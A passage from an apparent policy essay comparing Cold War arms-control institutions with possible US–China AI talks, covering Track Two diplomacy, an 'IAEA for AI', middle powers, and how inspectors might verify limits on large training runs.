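Specialists meet more often in unofficial talks known as Track Two, which think tanks and universities organise. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes several participants on why these talks help. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended sessions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said people could speak more candidly because they did not need to reach a public consensus. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credited years of quiet discussion with preparing the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans,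 not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Sarah Beran, a former American official, described how ideas moved from these talks into diplomacy. After China cut off direct military talks in 2022, American officials used Track Two to test how, and at what level, they might resume, then negotiated on those ideas through official channels. Her example is specific and comes from her time in government, though participants may overrate their own influence.

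Sacks's sessions took place in China, so their privacy, like that of the SALT talks, did not depend on neutral ground. In a longer negotiation, a neutral host could still spare delegates from working for months in a rival's capital. Above all, the AI talks lack people with the time, technical knowledge and authority to negotiate details.

The incident channel would be a suitable subject for AI talks. In 1971 the SALT delegations completed side agreements on nuclear accidents and the hot line while larger questions remained open. Delegations to AI talks could decide what counts as a serious incident, which facts an alert must contain and who must answer it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Testing the channel regularly would help both sides form that habit.

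### A permanent seat, and the dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

The most ambitious proposal for a permanent body is an agency modelled on the IAEA. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the AI company OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted the agency to inspect systems, restrict their use and require audits for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The following month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was favourable to the idea but that only member states could create such an agency.

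Ian Stewart, a researcher on nuclear non-proliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023 that the IAEA may not be the best model for regulating AI. Guterres's advisory body considered an international AI agency in its final report of September 2024 but did not recommend creating one yet. It thought stronger powers to monitor and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and concentrated.

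In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of organisation, which would certify that a country's laws and regulators met international standards and leave national authorities to supervise individual companies. Other countries could then restrict trade with those that lacked a certificate. International inspectors would not have to visit every developer's offices, but the system would depend on how honestly each government enforced its rules.

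The Trump administration rejects the whole approach. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China favours an international organisation, but in July 2025 it suggested basing it in Shanghai, which the United States would be unlikely to regard as neutral.

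The nuclear comparison is strongest for computing hardware. IAEA inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh uranium, and inspectors could similarly count the specialised chips used to train large models. The comparison is weakest for finished models, because anyone who obtains the files can copy them. The IAEA can also offer its members help with civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting checks. An AI agency would have less to offer, since companies already sell access to their models and publish some of them for free.

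The IAEA opened in Vienna while its members still disagreed about safeguards, so governments need not settle every question about inspection before choosing where to put an AI agency. But both superpowers already wanted a nuclear agency in 1956, so Austria only had to persuade them to put it in Vienna. A country that offers an attractive building and a generous headquarters agreement for an AI agency today would have to persuade the major powers to want one at all, which Austria could not have done.

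### A drafting group with its own stake

The neutral and non-aligned states could draft compromises at the European security conference because they were full participants and decisions required everyone's consent. The American–Chinese dialogue has only two participants, so a host would have no more say over its terms than Finland had in SALT.

Many other countries have a stake in the outcome, including the Netherlands, where the company ASML makes machines that chip manufacturers need. In November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to Elbalad (2026), an Egyptian news site citing the *South China Morning Post*. The Dutch minister, Tom Berendsen, also opposed an American bill to tighten controls on exports of chip-making equipment, saying such decisions belonged to his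 own government. John Gong, an economist who teaches in Beijing, said Europe was an important player in governing AI even though it was not a leading developer.

The Netherlands belongs to NATO, so its influence comes from its industry rather than neutrality. That may be enough for some negotiations, since China accepted NATO capitals as venues for trade talks. But the Netherlands also has a commercial interest in the rules on chip equipment, and other governments would read its drafts with that in mind. The neutral and non-aligned states' own interests also shaped their draft at Belgrade.

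Some proposals would give middle powers, influential states other than the superpowers, a much more forceful role. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, argues that a coalition of such states could agree to prevent superintelligence and use economic pressure to bring the superpowers in. The coalition would begin with a demand, which is the opposite of neutral convening. This might work if its members controlled something both superpowers needed, but neither superpower would then see them as impartial drafters.

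Conferences on military AI show the limits of convening talks without pressure on the major powers to agree. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its modest call to action. Three years later, only 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain signed a declaration, and the United States and China did not. The middle powers that were willing to write a text could not make it apply to the two largest developers of AI.

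### Scientists who build methods before a treaty

The Swedish-led seismologists are the most promising precedent because they began work eighteen years before governments started the final negotiations on a test ban. Scientists are already doing some similar work on AI. In 2024 several governments formed a network of national institutes that test advanced models, and its members have run joint tests to compare their methods. China was not a founder, so the network lacks the East–West membership that gave the seismic group much of its value.

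Suppose governments wanted to prepare for a limit on large training runs, in which a developer adjusts a model through repeated calculations on vast amounts of data. The limit might forbid using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train one model. A 2023 American executive order, which Trump later revoked, used that figure as a threshold for reporting.

An inspector could estimate the total from four quantities:

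operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time in seconds

The Nvidia H100, a training chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. Developers typically achieve less than half of this because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 such chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

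The inspector may know how many chips the building holds and how long they drew full power, but not what share of their top speed they reached. The table shows how much that share matters for the same chips over the same 29 days.

| Share of top speed | Operations | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0.75 × 10²⁶ | Below |
| 40 per cent | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | At the limit |
| 50 per cent | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Above |

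AI experts could carry out a training run of known size together, much as American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. They could record the run's power use and network traffic, then check how accurately they can estimate its size from those records.

They would also have to distinguish training from other work, as seismologists have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In a large training run, thousands of chips often calculate and exchange results in step, which can leave a pattern in the power supply and the traffic between machines. An operator could disguise the pattern by smoothing the power use. Some newer training methods have the model generate large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, which can look from outside much like a chatbot serving customers.

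Inspectors would learn more with access to the machines. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the fingerprints matched. If a developer hid a large run, its chips would hold fingerprints that matched no declared record.

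Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined a wider range of methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one approach failed, another might still catch a violation. But they warned that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so a government could not rely on them today.

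Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. About 8,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed could reach the limit in a year, and their site would use only around 11 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary data centres. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that China's Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and that its competitor DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A register based on Nvidia's sales would miss all of these. It would also have to record who was renting chips in third countries, a practice American officials had only just begun to restrict for Chinese customers.

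| | Seismic experts, from 1976 | Possible experts on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Waves in the ground | Operations used to train a model |
| Where the instruments stand | In dozens of countries, mostly far from test sites | In or near data centres, with the owner's consent |
| What causes false alarms | Earthquakes and quarry blasts | Chips serving customers or doing other research |
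| How someone could cheat | By muffling an explosion in a cavity | By splitting a run between sites or using undeclared chips |
| What the data could expose | Some information about test sites | Trade secrets, customers' data and the model itself |

The seismic group's history suggests how an AI group could begin. Governments could restrict the group to studying methods for checking compliance with a limit, and give it no authority to set the limit or accuse anyone of breaking it. Its members would include American and Chinese scientists, as well as scientists from countries that make chip equipment or host large data centres. The group could ask a third country to provide a small data centre containing both American and Chinese chips.

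One team would then run a mix of jobs there, some above a mock limit and some disguised as ordinary work. Two other teams, each with American and Chinese members, would try to identify the forbidden runs. One would use only power and network data, and the other would also use fingerprints. The group would publish how many forbidden runs each team missed and how many false alarms it raised.

Such trials reveal problems that are hard to see on paper, as the seismic trials did. An AI group could avoid conflicting results like those of 1991 by agreeing on one method of analysis before its first trial. On neutral ground, neither superpower would have to open its own data centres to the other's engineers while the methods were still untested. The United States would still have to permit Chinese scientists to work with the chips.

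This design is based on analogy, and no government has agreed to it. The group could still improve the methods without American and Chinese participation, but neither government would have much reason to trust the results.

### The five features together

| Feature | What it did in the Cold War | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing | Likely value for AI talks, inferred from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
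| Guaranteed entry | Let all governments attend permanent bodies | Existing UN agreements in Geneva and Vienna | Rules for private experts, and permission to share technology | Useful, but easy to find |
| Long technical talks in private | Turned SALT's general principles into exact limits | Track Two meetings and short official sessions | Specialist delegations with authority to negotiate | High, though it does not require neutral ground |
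| Permanent seat | Gave the IAEA a secure home for decades | The UN panel and dialogue | American support for an organisation with real powers | Low until both governments want one |
| Drafting group with a stake | Produced compromises on European security | Middle powers and their conferences on military AI | A seat in the American–Chinese dialogue | Low while the talks have two participants |
| Scientists working before a treaty | Designed and tested a monitoring network | Government testing institutes and research on verification | A joint group with American and Chinese members | High, if the methods keep up with the technology |

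### Where the comparison is weakest

The Cold War governments owned the missiles and armies they negotiated about, but private companies develop most of the leading AI systems. A government must pass a law, sign a contract or apply pressure to make those companies keep a promise it has made abroad. Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin in November 2026 that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would at least focus the talks on the organisations that make the decisions.

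Even companies that intend to obey the rules also have reasons to resist inspection. Seismic recordings had little commercial value, whereas a leading model may have cost a great deal to train, and a competitor could use a stolen copy immediately. The Trump administration accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on the American models' answers. An American developer would want very strong guarantees before it let an international team with Chinese members inspect its computers.

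The speed of change is an even greater difficulty. The seismologists could spend twenty years refining their network because a kiloton was the same size of explosion in 1996 as in 1976, but 10²⁶ operations will soon be enough to train a more capable AI model. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match the result of a 10²⁶-operation run with one-eighth of the computing, and the hidden site would need about 1,000 chips instead of 8,000.

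Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but it would soon cover many more laboratories and ordinary businesses. They could also limit what models can do, as measured by tests. That would track the danger more closely, but test results depend on how well examiners draw out a model's abilities, and a developer could hide some of them. Either way, a method that takes ten years to agree on would probably be out of date by the time it was adopted, so an expert group would have to revise it every few months, and governments would have to accept the revisions without renegotiating the whole agreement.

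Swedish seismologists could detect a Soviet nuclear explosion without asking Moscow, but software sends out no signal that a distant country can record. Satellites can find very large data centres by their buildings and cooling equipment but cannot see what the chips inside are calculating. Once training is over, someone can move the finished model on a few storage devices. Neutral scientists could therefore contribute much less on their own than the seismologists did, and would depend on access from the start.

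Finally, the United States and China have little need of a third country to bring them together, because they already meet in each other's countries. By late November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their defence officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

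A neutral meeting place might become more useful if direct contact breaks down, as it did between the two militaries in 2022. The current contacts also depend heavily on the two leaders and on trade. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States imposed new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Because the AI dialogue runs through the trade consultations, a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt it. A separate technical group in Geneva or Singapore would be less exposed to such disputes, although either government could still recall its experts.
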